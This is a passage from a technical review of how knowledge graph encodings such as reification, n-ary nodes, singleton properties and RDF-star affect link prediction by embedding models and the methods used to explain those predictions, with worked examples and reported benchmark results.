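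If the graph had a separate type for every subtype of a disease, each type would have few members, so a rule about one of them would have few examples to support it. RDF lets a graph define one type as a subclass of another, so S can be an infectious disease, a disease and a disorder at once.

A fact can also be modeled as either a type or a relation. Weikum and colleagues give the triples (Bob Dylan, type, Nobel Laureate) and (Bob Dylan, has won, Nobel Prize in Literature). The type makes it easy to find all laureates, but an explanation based on the type can't show that the prize was for literature.

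Another choice is whether to store facts that follow from others. In W3C's primer, *is a good friend of* is a special case of *is a friend of*, so a program can derive the second relation from the first. The RDF standard lets software make all, some or none of the derived facts available. A graph that stores both facts gives an explanation method more to cite, but the facts overlap. If the method deletes the *friend* fact and retrains the model, the *good friend* fact remains and may support the same prediction. If the graph stores only the *good friend* fact, the method can't return the *friend* fact.

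Inverse links cause the same difficulty. A graph may store both (Bob Dylan, composed, Blowin' in the Wind) and (Blowin' in the Wind, composed by, Bob Dylan). If a medical graph stores both (S, treated by, E) and (E, treats, S), a removal test has to delete both triples to remove the fact. If the graph stores each fact once, R-GCN avoids the problem because it builds the reverse link from the stored triple.

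Values such as 5 mg or a date are called literals in RDF, and they may appear only as the tail of a triple. Every use of the same literal refers to the same node. With n-ary nodes, all treatments at 5 mg therefore link to one node, which creates a path between any two drugs given at that dose. This path has no pharmacological meaning. An embedding model that treats literals as ordinary entities also does not automatically place 5 mg near 6 mg. Some models, such as that of Alivanistos and colleagues, leave literals out altogether. An explanation of such a model could not faithfully give the dose as a reason, even if the graph contained it.

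### What the encoding does to reach, search and readability

The effects below are deductions from how the methods work, so we can't tell from them how often a prediction or an explanation gets worse in practice. Egami and colleagues did measure accuracy, and found clear differences between encodings on a simple graph but minimal ones on a complex graph.

The chain from D through G and E to S has three links in plain triples. With an n-ary node for every fact, it has six:

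```
D --- G --- E --- S
D --- N1 --- G --- N2 --- E --- N3 --- S
```

In a two-layer graph neural network, the vectors for D and S together cover the whole chain in the plain graph. In the n-ary graph, D's vector covers the links through N1 to G, and S's vector covers the links through N3 to E. Neither covers the two links around N2, which represent the fact that E targets G. That fact may have influenced the starting vectors of G and E during training, but a method that searches only the links covered by the two layers won't find it.

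A third layer covers the rest of the chain but brings in many more neighbours. The designer can also use n-ary nodes only for facts that have details to store. If only treatments use n-ary nodes, the chain D–G–E–N3–S has four links, which two layers at each end exactly cover.

Standard reification lengthens paths in the same way. Alivanistos and colleagues show a pattern of two connected facts with one qualifier each. In hyper-relational form, the pattern has three nodes and two links. After reification, it has nine nodes and eight links, and its ends are four links apart instead of two.

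Reification also creates meaningless short paths. If every statement node has a link to the node *Statement*, any two drugs with a reified fact are at most four links apart, along the path D, N1, *Statement*, N2, E. Reifying all of FB15k-237 would give *Statement* 310,116 neighbours. A method that returns paths could then explain a prediction with a path that shows only that D and E both appear in statements. Leaving out the type triples, as Egami and colleagues did in converting one of their datasets, removes this hub, but the node *treats* still connects every drug that treats anything.

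Rule miners, programs that search a graph for patterns, usually limit the length of a rule. In the plain graph, a miner can find this closed-path rule, whose condition has three links: if X targets A, Z targets A and Z treats Y, then X treats Y. In the n-ary graph, the same condition has six links, so a miner with a limit of three gets from D only as far as N2. It also misses the shorter chain, in which D targets G and G is associated with S, because that chain now has four links.

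Raising the limit makes the search take more computation. Suppose every entity takes part in 43 facts, the average number of triples per entity in FB15k-237. There are then 43³, or about 80,000, ways to follow three plain links from D. If each fact becomes an n-ary node that leads to three other things, there are 129³, or about 2.1 million, ways to follow three facts.

A method that searches only the head's own triples, as Kelpie does, returns (D, targets, G) in the plain graph. In the n-ary graph, it returns (N1, drug, D), which links D to an unnamed node. In RDF, a node without a global name is a blank node, which W3C's primer compares to a variable in algebra. A pharmacologist learns from this triple only that D is the drug in something.

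The removal test behind the method still works, because deleting this one triple disconnects D from the whole fact. A program can also repair the explanation by looking up N1's other triples and showing the full fact. But for a treatment, the full fact includes the dose and the trial, and the model may not have used either. A reader who takes the trial as a reason for the prediction would then have a plausible explanation that is not faithful.

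The number of triples also becomes a poor measure of an explanation's length. Four triples can represent four facts in a plain graph but a single treatment in an n-ary graph, so an explanation with more triples in the n-ary graph may be the simpler one.

Intermediate nodes also change the question a researcher puts to the model. In the plain graph, the researcher asks it to complete (D, treats, ?). The n-ary graph has no *treats* link to complete, and an unrecorded treatment has no node, so the researcher has to add a node, link it to D and ask for its disease. Egami and colleagues make a similar point about reification. The original question is which award the film *Richard III* received, but in the reified graph the model has to predict the object of an unnamed statement, so an explanation of its answer explains a different triple.

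Singleton properties avoid the longer paths, but they give each treatment its own relation. TransE learned where to place S from the vector of *treats*, which all treatments share. With singleton properties, training can set the vector of *treats#2* to whatever leads from E to S, so the triple doesn't constrain D. Rule miners have the same problem, because a pattern of relations that each occur once has only one example. The triple that connects *treats#2* to *treats* could help, but in it *treats#2* is an entity, and most models keep separate vectors for entities and relations. Egami and colleagues note that this double role disappears when they convert the data for StarE, a model for hyper-relational facts.

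RDF-star and hyper-relational facts keep both the short path and the shared relation, but they need models that can take the annotations as input. TransE has no input for qualifiers. If a researcher drops them so that TransE can use the data, the model learns from plain triples, and no faithful explanation of its predictions can include the dose.

### Simple graphs or rich ones?

The main argument for simple graphs is that their paths are short. The chain "D targets G, and G is associated with S" takes two triples, which most people can follow, and ordinary embedding models, graph neural networks and rule miners can use them without changes. Weikum and colleagues add that intermediate nodes make a graph tedious to query, because a question that needed one link now needs a path.

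A rich graph can show whether a reason is a good one. Suppose disease S arises because G is overactive. A drug that inhibits G may help, while a drug that activates G may make the disease worse. If the graph has only the relation *targets*, the same chain through G connects both drugs to S, so both get the same explanation. Bertl and Sinno warn that a path may involve the wrong tissue or reverse cause and effect, and a reader can notice these errors only if the graph records the tissue and the direction of causation.

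Context can also change which answer is right. Alivanistos and colleagues give the example of asking where the discoverer of the law of the photoelectric effect got a bachelor's degree. Without the qualifier for the degree, every university where Einstein studied would count as an answer. Provenance is the record of where a fact came from. It lets a pharmacologist who sees that a reason comes from trial T read the trial and judge how much weight the reason deserves.

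Some of this detail can be added without lengthening the paths. Replacing *targets* with *inhibits* and *activates* adds the direction of effect without adding a node, although it leaves fewer training examples for each relation. Dose, tissue and source are harder to add this way because they describe the whole fact.

Weikum and colleagues describe a hybrid for such cases that links the two most important participants directly and puts the rest in an intermediate node. This gives a model a short path and keeps the details in the graph. If the intermediate node also links to both participants, however, the graph contains the fact twice. A method that deletes only (E, treats, S) leaves the route through the intermediate node intact, as with the overlapping triples about Penarth, so it has to delete both versions together.

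Another option is to keep the rich graph as the master copy and derive a plain one for training. Once a method has found that D targets G, a program can look up the tissue, the dose and the source in the rich graph and show them as background rather than as reasons for the prediction. A program can turn a rich graph into plain triples in a single pass, but as the conversion of Freebase showed, it can't recover the original facts from those triples.

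## Does the knowledge model change what the learner predicts?

A faithful explanation can include only what the model used. If two encodings of the same facts lead a model to the same answers for the same reasons, the choice between them affects only how the explanation reads. If the answers differ, the encoding is one of the reasons for the prediction. In experiments, the encoding's effect on predictions has ranged from almost nothing to the difference between a good model and random guessing.

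### The same facts in three encodings

Egami and colleagues compared standard reification, singleton properties and RDF-star on WD50K, a set of Wikidata facts with qualifiers. They first used StarE to predict the tail of each fact. StarE combines a transformer with a graph neural network that takes qualifiers as input.

| Encoding | MRR | Hits@1 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reification | 0.11 | 0.066 | 0.20 |
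| Singleton property | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| RDF-star | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

StarE scores much worse on the reified graph, but Egami and colleagues argue that the comparison is unfair because the prediction task is different. In the reified graph, StarE has to predict the object of the unnamed statement node N instead of the award that the film *Richard III* received. The model can learn a useful vector for the film, which appears in other triples, but it learns almost nothing about N, which is the head of a single triple. RDF-star also has an advantage because StarE's input format matches the original WD50K data.

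The researchers therefore designed a task that is the same in every encoding. The model is given a statement and the relation of one of its qualifiers, and has to predict the qualifier's value. For the award to *Richard III*, it has to complete (statement, winner, ?) with Laurence Olivier. The statement is the node N in reification, the property *award received#1* in the singleton encoding, and a whole triple in RDF-star. Every statement in the test set also appears in the training set, so the model never has to handle an unknown statement.

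The model for this task first takes random walks through the graph and gives similar vectors to nodes and relations that appear in similar surroundings, as word2vec does for words. TransE then continues the training from these vectors. The researchers also tried their own variant, TransU, which gives a singleton property the same vector whether it appears as an entity or as a relation. They tuned the settings separately for each encoding.

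They ran the task on WD50K and on KGRC-RDF, a graph of mystery stories that records who did what, where, when and why. KGRC-RDF comes from a contest in which programs have to name the culprit and explain their reasoning. Unlike the statements in WD50K, its statements refer to other statements. The table gives the MRR for each combination.

| Encoding | WD50K, TransE | WD50K, TransU | Stories, TransE | Stories, TransU |
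|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reification | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Singleton property | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| RDF-star | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

On WD50K, reification moved from last place to first. On the stories, the encodings score nearly the same. With TransE, singleton properties have the best Hits@1 (0.25, against 0.21 for reification), while reification has the best Hits@10 (0.59, against 0.56). Egami and colleagues don't report the spread across random seeds, so gaps this small may be due to chance.

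Scores for singleton properties probably collapsed on WD50K because most of the singleton relations link only one pair of entities, which is too little for TransE to learn a useful vector. The singleton graph has 29,158 relations, against 138 in the reified graph. TransU made the scores worse, and the researchers suspect that a vector can't serve well both as an entity's position and as a shift between two other entities. Scores on the story graph did not collapse, although it has 2,323 relations in the singleton encoding, against 44 with reification. One possible reason is that events in a story link to each other, which gives the model more triples to learn from for each event.

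Rare relations are hard to learn in ordinary graphs too. *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sardina, Kelleher and O'Sullivan, 2024) describes work by Kotnis and colleagues, who found that four embedding models learned rare relations much less reliably than common ones, however the false triples for training were generated. Replacing *targets* with more specific, and therefore rarer, relations such as *inhibits* and *activates* may thus reduce accuracy.

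The best random-walk length also depended on the encoding. On the story graph, it was about 9 for reification, 6 for RDF-star and 3 for singleton properties. Using one length for all three would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage. An explanation method with a fixed limit on path length could do the same.

The matched task tests whether a model can fill in a detail of a known fact, such as the dose of a recorded treatment, not whether it can discover that D treats S. The study's only evidence on discovery is the StarE scores, which its authors consider unfair.

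### Which encoding suits which use?

An encoding also has to suit the people who read and query the graph. Iglesias-Molina, Ahrabian and colleagues (2023) compared standard reification, RDF-star, n-ary nodes and Wikidata's qualifiers for browsing, querying and graph completion in *Comparison of Knowledge Graph Representations for Consumer Scenarios*. For browsing, they had participants answer real-world questions using a web interface and a query tool. For querying, they measured how long queries took and how complex they were, on synthetic and real data. For completion, they trained several machine-learning models on the different encodings.

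*Finding Answers (About the Best Way to Find Answers)* (Cohen, 2023) quotes Jay Pujara, one of the researchers, as saying, "There was not a clear winner." No encoding was always best for any one task, although qualifiers seemed to work well in all three tasks. The completion results are the least certain. Egami and colleagues point out that the study lacked an embedding model for RDF-star and did not address the unfairness they later found in their own StarE test. The browsing results are still relevant to explanations, because a pharmacologist who wants to check a reason has to look it up in the graph.

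A database may also change the encoding without the user noticing. Alivanistos and colleagues note that some databases convert hyper-relational facts to reified triples internally, and they want models to be robust to such changes in the graph's structure.

### Patient records in two ontologies

A much larger effect appeared in a medical experiment. In *Predicting clinical outcomes from patient care pathways represented with temporal knowledge graphs*, Jhee, Megina and colleagues (2025) generated records for 10,000 artificial patients with a ruptured brain aneurysm, based on the statistics of 552 real patients at Nantes University Hospital. Each record has 30 features, including eight timed events such as a drug or a procedure. The task was to predict whether the patient goes home, goes to rehabilitation or dies.

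The same records were represented in two ontologies, SPHN and CARE-SM. SPHN, which the five Swiss academic hospitals use, links a patient almost directly to diagnoses, drugs and procedures. CARE-SM, originally designed for rare diseases, describes the role a person plays in each procedure and the source of each observation, so a patient is further from these features in the graph.

The main model was an R-GCN with a small extra network that turns literals, such as a patient's age, into vectors. Each score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over ten runs. Random guessing would score 0.50.

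| Data | Model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SPHN | R-GCN with literals, 3 layers | 0.91 |
| CARE-SM | R-GCN with literals, 3 layers | 0.50 |
| CARE-SM | R-GCN with literals, 5 layers | 0.50 |
| SPHN | TransE | 0.50 |
| CARE-SM | TransE | 0.49 |
| Plain table | Random forest | 0.71 |

With CARE-SM, the network did no better than guessing. The longer paths may explain this, although going from three to five layers did not help, and Jhee and colleagues did not try more because of the computation required. The conversion may also have contributed. CARE-SM adds a fourth element to its triples to record their context, and the researchers had to rewrite these as plain triples because embedding methods can't take four elements. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the ontology from that of its conversion, and it covers only two ontologies and artificial patients. It does show that the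 choice of encoding can determine whether there is a useful prediction to explain. TransE failed with both ontologies, so a test with TransE alone would have missed the difference.

Jhee and colleagues also removed parts of the SPHN graph. Without any literals, the AUC was 0.64, and the network almost never identified the patients who died. With literals but no information on time, it was 0.85. Adding time raised it to 0.91, whether as timestamps, as *before* links between consecutive events, or as both. Adding the *before* links that software can infer between non-consecutive events left the AUC at 0.91.

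The explanations could differ even though the scores are equal. An explanation could cite the hour at which doctors inserted a breathing tube if the graph has timestamps, but only that they did so before giving a certain drug if it has *before* links. Derived links also repeat information already in the graph. For four events in a row, software can derive three more *before* links from the three between neighbours, so deleting one of the six may not change the prediction.

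### Inverse links that give the answer away

Some knowledge modelling choices raise a learner's score without making it better at finding new facts. According to *Freebase Datasets for Robust Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction Models*, Freebase deliberately stores its relations in reverse pairs. FB15k inherited many of these pairs and split them at random between training and test sets. This causes leakage, which Diliso, Barile and colleagues (2026) define in *JediKG* as a test triple being the inverse of a training triple.

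TransE shows how the leak works. Suppose the hidden test triple is (E, treats, S) and the training set contains (S, treated by, E). From other pairs, TransE learns that *treated by* is the opposite shift to *treats*, so if *treats* is (2, 0), *treated by* is (−2, 0). Fitting the training triple places E at S + (−2, 0). This also places S at E + (2, 0), as the hidden triple requires, so the model predicts that triple correctly without learning anything about drugs or genes.

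FB15k has 1,345 relations and 592,213 triples, according to the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face. The repaired version, FB15k-237, has 237 relations and about half as many triples. WN18, a graph of word meanings, had the same fault because it stored both *hypernym* (a more general term) and its inverse, *hyponym*. Its repaired version is WN18RR.

Leakage also makes explanations uninformative. The most faithful reason for predicting (E, treats, S) is then (S, treated by, E), which is the same fact in reverse, so a pharmacologist learns nothing from it. An explanation method that returns this triple would still do very well in a removal test, since deleting it and retraining may be enough to make the prediction disappear. Results on FB15k and WN18 can therefore overstate the quality of both the explanation method and the model.

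Besides inverse pairs, Freebase has two other unusual features, its intermediate nodes and its detailed system of types. *Freebase Datasets for Robust Evaluation* provides versions of the graph with and without each of the three, so researchers can measure the effect of each feature separately. That was hard with Freebase86m, the earlier full-scale dataset. According to *Analyzing Freebase and Dataset Creation for Evaluating Link Prediction*, it mixes all three features with administrative data about running Freebase.

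FB15k-CVT is a smaller dataset that restores the intermediate nodes missing from FB15k. In preliminary tests on it, models that multiply vectors, such as DistMult, looked more promising than models that add them, such as TransE. A possible reason is the way TransE adds vectors. Suppose node N1 records that D treats S at 10 mg, and N2 records that D treats U at 5 mg. Each node has a *drug* link to D, so an exact fit requires N1 + *drug* = D and N2 + *drug* = D, which puts N1 and N2 at the same point. Their *disease* links then put S and U at the same point, and their *dose* links do the same to 10 mg and 5 mg. Training doesn't reach an exact fit, but TransE still tends to merge the nodes meant to keep the two treatments separate.

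### Models that favour well-connected nodes

Link predictors tend to favour hubs, which are nodes with far more links than most others, whatever the links mean. Sardina and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bonner and colleagues trained five embedding models on Hetionet and ranked genes for 137 diseases. For every disease, the models favoured genes with many links. They ranked well-connected genes with no known link to a disease above less-connected genes whose link to that disease was in the training data. Deleting a gene's links lowered its rank, and adding links raised it.

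Common benchmarks hide this bias because their test sets contain many questions about hubs. Sardina and colleagues report that a model can appear to perform well on FB15k-237 or WN18RR after learning only a few nodes well. They also describe a test by Zietz and colleagues, who split Hetionet into one graph per relation and predicted its links from simple counts, such as how many links each node has. The counts alone predicted the links with high accuracy, although this is easier in a graph with one relation than in a full knowledge graph.

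Hub bias also affects removal tests. If deleting a triple about a gene lowers the gene's rank, the model may have relied on the triple's content, or the rank may have fallen only because the gene has one fewer link. A useful control is to delete other random triples about the same gene and see whether its rank falls as far.

A model's predictions depend more on the relations once a graph has fewer links to hubs. One way to measure this is to replace relations with random ones, leaving only those under test intact, and see how much worse the predictions get. For drug–disease predictions by RotatE, this lowered the score by 2% on GNBR, a graph of relations that software extracted from medical abstracts, and by 23% on Hetionet. After a program had deleted three quarters of the triples, mostly ones that involved hubs, the same scrambling lowered the score by 22% on GNBR and 60% on Hetionet. When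 as many triples were deleted at random instead, the drops were only 7% and 28%, so the smaller size of the graph explains little of the change.

Random relations remove meaning and also add false facts. A milder test gives every link the same label, *relates*, and the damage from this hardly changed as the hubs lost their links. The scrambling results therefore show that relations influence predictions more when hubs have fewer links, but they are weaker evidence that the models then use the biology in those relations. In the full GNBR graph, RotatE performed almost as well without correct relations. An explanation that cites "D inhibits G" for a prediction there may be plausible, but the model might have made the same prediction from "D causes G".

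Some hubs come from the knowledge model itself, such as the node *Statement* in a reified graph. The designer's choice of what to include in the graph also affects predictions. In *Why Graph Topology Matters*, the chip company Graphcore describes a study it did with the drug company AstraZeneca, using five biomedical graphs and five embedding models. For links such as drug–gene and drug–disease, small, well-curated graphs often gave more accurate predictions than larger graphs covering more kinds of interaction.

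The study also examined triples whose head and tail are connected by a second route through another node, as D and S are through G. This second route made predictions more accurate when the head and tail had few links, but its effect was unclear for hubs. The same was true of DistMult, whose formula can't explicitly represent a chain of relations. Chains through a shared gene are therefore more plausible explanations for predictions about little-studied drugs and diseases than for predictions about hubs, though better accuracy doesn't prove that the model used a particular chain.

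### What changes when the graph keeps its rules?

FB15k-237, WN18RR and most other benchmarks contain only links between entities, without the ontology's rules. Models trained on them can make nonsensical predictions, such as (Barack Obama, is father of, USA), an example from *Sem@K* (Hubert, Brun and colleagues, 2023). The MRR doesn't reveal such errors because it depends only on the rank of the right answer, not on what the other answers are.

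Sem@K measures the share of a model's top K answers that have a type the relation allows. If a model's top three answers to (D, treats, ?) are two diseases and a gene, Sem@3 is 2/3. Hubert and colleagues found that models with better Sem@K scores did not necessarily have better MRRs. They also found that models quickly learn to predict entities of the right type from the links between entities alone, although further training may improve one score while worsening the other. A model can thus learn to answer (D, treats, ?) with diseases even if its graph contains no types that an explanation could include.

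*JediKG* (Diliso, Barile and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of eleven datasets that lets researchers study the effect of rules directly. The datasets come from six knowledge graphs, on subjects from general knowledge to railways and Italian cultural heritage, and keep the rules of the original ontologies. Some of these rules state that two types have no members in common. A program can use such a rule to derive triples that are certainly false, which can replace triples made by random swaps in training.

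They tested the rules on ArCo-10, the set about Italian cultural heritage. A program added TransE's predictions to the graph one at a time, starting with the most confident, and a reasoner (software that applies the rules) checked for contradictions. The first contradiction came with the 1,426th prediction. A false prediction can pass this check, since (D, treats, T) breaks no rule even if D does nothing for T. When a prediction fails, the reasoner can list a minimal set of facts and rules that contradict each other. This list explains why the prediction can't be accepted alongside the rest of the graph, and a person can read it without knowing anything about vectors.

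JediKG's construction method can also add derived facts to a graph. In its version of YAGO3-10, a set of general facts, this raised the number of statements about entities' types from 1.3 million to 3.1 million. Researchers can switch this step off, so they could train the same model on both versions and check whether its predictions and explanations change. They can't yet do the same for literals, such as ages, doses and dates, because JediKG leaves them out. In the aneurysm experiment, removing literals from the SPHN graph hurt results more than removing any other part.

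## How are predictions from knowledge graph embeddings explained?

Explaining an embedding model's prediction requires finding the training triples that most influenced it. Retraining the model without each candidate set of triples takes far too long, so the methods below use less computation to estimate the effect of removing each set.

### Necessary and sufficient explanations

Lonardi and colleagues define both kinds of explanation by the rank of the predicted answer. Let R be its rank in the original model, and let R′ be its rank after someone removes a set X of training triples and retrains the model. The effect of X is

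Ψ(X) = R′ − R

A necessary explanation is the smallest non-empty set of training triples that has the largest effect.

In the running example, TransE ranks S first as the answer to (D, treats, ?). Suppose the only possible answers are D, E, G, S and another disease, T, and other treatments in the graph keep *treats* at (2, 0). If we remove (D, targets, G), nothing places D near E, and retraining might put D at (0, 4) instead of (0, 1). If we remove (E, treats, S), only G's link to S remains, and retraining might put S at (2, 5). The table shows how far each entity is from the sum of the vectors for D and *treats*.

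| Possible answer | Full graph | Without (D, targets, G) | Without (E, treats, S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 3.6 | 2 |
| G | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| T | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Rank of S** | **1** | **4** | **5** |

Removing (D, targets, G) has an effect of 3. Removing (E, treats, S) has an effect of 4, which drops the prediction to fifth place, the worst possible rank. Removing more triples cannot have a larger effect, so the necessary explanation is (E, treats, S) alone. The new positions of D and S depend partly on chance, so another training run could give (D, targets, G) the larger effect.

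Rossi and colleagues, who developed Kelpie, define a necessary explanation more narrowly, as the smallest set of triples about D whose removal changes the model's top answer. D has only one triple, so this definition gives (D, targets, G).

A sufficient explanation is the smallest set of triples that can produce the prediction on its own. The strict test is to train the model on these triples alone and check how closely the answer keeps its rank. Embedding models can hardly learn useful vectors from a few triples, so Rossi and colleagues test whether the explanation transfers to other entities. For example, they could pick ten other drugs for which the model doesn't rank S first. For each drug F, they would add the triple (F, targets, G) and estimate the new rank of S. If S moves from 21st to 3rd place, it has moved up 18 of the 20 possible places, which gives a score of 0.9. The explanation's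 score is the average over the ten drugs.

A necessary explanation gives the reasons specific to D. A sufficient explanation is closer to a rule, in this case that drugs targeting G treat S. Ten entities are weak support for a rule, since they are less than 0.1% of the entities in FB15k-237. When a prediction is wrong, a necessary explanation can identify the facts that caused the error, and a sufficient one can identify facts the model would have needed to get the answer right.

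### Estimating influence from the vectors

CRIAGE and Data Poisoning, both from 2019, estimate a triple's influence without retraining the model. Both were designed as attacks that look for the triple whose removal or addition damages a prediction most. The triple whose removal does the most damage also serves as a necessary explanation.

Both use a first-order approximation, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance. If a score has a slope of 2 with respect to one number in a vector, and removing a triple changes that number by −0.1, the score should fall by about 0.2. The estimate is good for small changes and less reliable for large ones.

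CRIAGE applies the approximation to the change in the model's loss when a triple is missing. This gives a formula for the change in the prediction's score, so a program can compute it for every candidate triple and return the one whose removal lowers the score most. According to Rossi and colleagues, CRIAGE only considers triples whose tail is the prediction's head or tail. For (D, treats, S), these are (E, treats, S) and (G, associated with, S). CRIAGE can't return (D, targets, G), but it could if the graph stored the same fact as (G, targeted by, D). Rossi and colleagues also find it unclear how to adapt the formula to models such as TransE, which add vectors instead of multiplying them.

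Data Poisoning shifts the head's vector slightly in the direction that lowers the prediction's score fastest. It then finds the head's training triples whose scores fall most under the same shift. During training, these triples pulled the vector in the direction that raises the prediction's score, so the method treats them as support for the prediction.

DistMult, which multiplies three vectors position by position and sums the products, makes the calculation easy to follow. Let D = (1, 1), *treats* = (1, 0.5) and S = (2, 1), so (D, treats, S) scores 2.5. The slope for each number in D is the product of the other two vectors at that position, which gives (2, 0.5). A step of 0.1 against the slope moves D to (0.8, 0.95). Suppose D has two training triples:

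- (D, targets, G), with *targets* = (1, 0) and G = (3, 1), falls from 3 to 2.4.
- (D, sold as, tablet), with *sold as* = (0, 1) and *tablet* = (1, 1), falls from 1 to 0.95.

The method returns (D, targets, G) because its score falls by 0.6, while the other candidate's falls by only 0.05. The search takes little compute because it needs one slope for the prediction and two scores per candidate. A wider version also considers triples one link further away and estimates how the effect of removing them would spread to the prediction.

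Neither method needs types or an ontology, but the direction of the links matters. Lonardi and colleagues describe a simpler version of Data Poisoning in which the candidates are triples with the same head as the prediction. This version would have no candidates for a prediction with head D in an n-ary graph where D appears only as the tail of triples such as (N1, drug, D).

### Retraining one entity

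Kelpie can estimate the effect of removing several triples together because it retrains the head's vector for each set it tests. A prefilter first measures how many links separate the other entity in each triple about D from S, and keeps the 20 triples with the smallest distances. For example, (D, targets, G) has a distance of 1 because G is one link from S. Rossi and colleagues also tried favouring entities whose type resembles that of the predicted answer, and the results were similar.

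To test a set X, Kelpie creates a new entity, called a mimic, with a random starting vector. It trains the mimic on D's triples except those in X and keeps all other vectors fixed. It trains a second mimic on all of D's triples. It estimates the effect of X as the difference between the ranks of S for the two mimics. Comparing two mimics, rather than a mimic and D itself, removes some of the noise that retraining adds.

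This takes far less computation than full retraining, but it misses part of the effect, because full retraining without (D, targets, G) could also change the vectors of G and S. It also works poorly for entities with few triples. Without (D, targets, G), the mimic of D has no triples to train on and stays at its random starting point, so the estimated effect depends on chance.

Kelpie first tests each triple alone. If removing one lowers the answer's rank by enough places, typically five, Kelpie returns that triple. Otherwise it tries pairs, then sets of three and four, starting with those whose triples had the largest average effect when tested alone. After each failed test, it may move on to the next size, and the chance of this is higher when the latest effect is small relative to the best so far at the current size. For example, if the best pair so far has an effect of 4 and the latest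 pair has an effect of 1, the chance of moving on to sets of three is 1 − 1/4 = 75%. If no set passes, Kelpie returns the one with the largest effect.

Kelpie doesn't need types, but it searches only the head's own triples, so it can't return (E, treats, S), which had the larger effect in the example above.

### Rules as explanations

The AnyBURL explainer (2022) uses the rule learner AnyBURL, which samples paths from a graph and replaces their entities with variables. From (Alice, lives in, Netherlands) and (Netherlands, language is, Dutch), it can learn the rule that people speak the language of the country they live in. The explainer finds the rules that lead to the predicted triple and picks the one with the highest confidence, the share of cases in which the rule's conclusion holds.

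Suppose the graph supports two rules for (D, treats, S):

- If a drug shares a target with a drug that treats a disease, it treats that disease too. This holds for 40 of 100 drug–disease pairs.
- If a drug targets a gene associated with a disease, it treats that disease. This holds for 10 of 50 pairs.

The explainer picks the rule about shared targets, with a confidence of 0.4, and returns one of the triples that satisfy it, such as (D, targets, G).

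The explainer does not use the embedding model, so it takes the same time for every model and gives the same reason for TransE as for ComplEx. The rule supports the prediction, but the model may have relied on something else. *eXpath* (Sun, Shi and Tong, 2024) describes two such failures on FB15k. In one, ConvE predicted that the film *Porco Rosso* comes from Japan, and the explainer returned the fact that the film is an anime. The rule behind it had a confidence of 0.85, but removing the fact and retraining did not change the prediction's rank. In the other, ComplEx predicted that Jonathan Pryce acted in a *Pirates of the Caribbean* film, and the explainer returned the link from that film to its prequel. Removing this link had no effect either, because the graph also stores the inverse link, from the prequel to its sequel.

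Galárraga (2023), in *Effects of Locality and Rule Language on Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, learns rules from the model's own predictions. For one relation at a time, the method records whether the model scores true triples and corrupted copies of them above a threshold. The rule miner AMIE then looks for rules that predict these results, and a logistic regression weights the rules so that together they imitate the model.

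Earlier studies had used only rules without constants, such as "people born in a country speak its official language". Galárraga also allowed rules with constants, which name particular entities, such as "US nationals speak English". On FB15k-237, rules without constants reproduced ComplEx's predictions with an AUC of 0.71, and adding rules with constants raised this to 0.93. For TransE, the AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.95. On WN18RR and YAGO3-10, the miner found no usable rules without constants.

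Galárraga also tested whether local rules work better than rules for the whole graph, with mixed results. The local rules covered either a cluster of triples with similar vectors or the triples around a single prediction. Without constants, the AUC for ComplEx on FB15k-237 fell from 0.71 with rules for the whole graph to 0.64 with rules around single predictions. With constants, it rose from 0.93 to 0.95, and the MRR for reproducing the model's ranking of heads rose from 0.31 to 0.44. On WN18RR, the same change lowered that MRR from 0.93 to 0.38.

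For ComplEx on FB15k-237, rules with constants learned on clusters explained 130 relations, while ordinary global rules explained 18. The number of rules rose from 730 to 507,000. That is too many for a person to read, but a single prediction can be explained using only the rules whose conditions it meets.

The rules can reveal faults in a model, as with one rule for ComplEx that infers that authors are male. They also show that models differ. Galárraga found global rules with constants for ComplEx on 47 relations, but ComplEx and TransE had a rule in common on only three of them. This is a reason to doubt explanations that ignore the model, such as those of the AnyBURL explainer.

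### Grouping triples by type

*Explanation of Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2024) extends Kelpie with the types from the graph's ontology. If D targets five genes of the type *kinase gene*, the method merges the genes into one node and the five triples into one, (D, targets, kinase gene). Kelpie then trains its mimic with all five triples removed at once. The explanation can give only the type or also list the five genes.

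The method can form the groups at three levels of detail. In an example about Keanu Reeves, the coarsest level puts four cyberpunk films in one group because they have the same type. The next level separates the two films that also have a *hasActor* link, and the finest separates films with different distributors. Smaller groups reduce the risk of overlooking a single important triple, but they leave more candidates to test.

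Barile and colleagues also changed the prefilter so that a link counts as shorter if the entities it joins share more types. For the prediction that Barack Obama is a US national, Kelpie's prefilter treats Honolulu and Obamacare alike if both are one link from the United States. The new prefilter ranks Honolulu higher because it shares more types with the United States.

This approach requires an ontology and a graph that doesn't contradict it. The researchers used DB50K and DB100K, two samples of DBpedia, and YAGO4-20, a sample of the general knowledge graph YAGO4. They retrieved the types for the DBpedia samples separately, and a reasoner derived further types. Both DBpedia samples contradicted their ontology, and YAGO4-20 had types that could not have any members. These faults would have prevented the reasoner from working properly, so the researchers repaired them by hand.

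The experiments tested necessary explanations for 100 correct predictions per model and graph. The table compares Kelpie with the coarsest grouping and the original prefilter. The drop in Hits@1 is the share of predictions that lost first place after the explanation's facts were removed and the model was fully retrained.

| Graph | Model | Sets tested, Kelpie | Sets tested, grouped | Drop in Hits@1, Kelpie | Drop in Hits@1, grouped |
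|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB100K | TransE | 2,568 | 1,953 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| DB100K | ConvE | 1,590 | 1,083 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| DB100K | ComplEx | 2,682 | 1,783 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| YAGO4-20 | TransE | 2,614 | 1,437 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| YAGO4-20 | ConvE | 5,349 | 3,360 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| YAGO4-20 | ComplEx | 3,882 | 1,515 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

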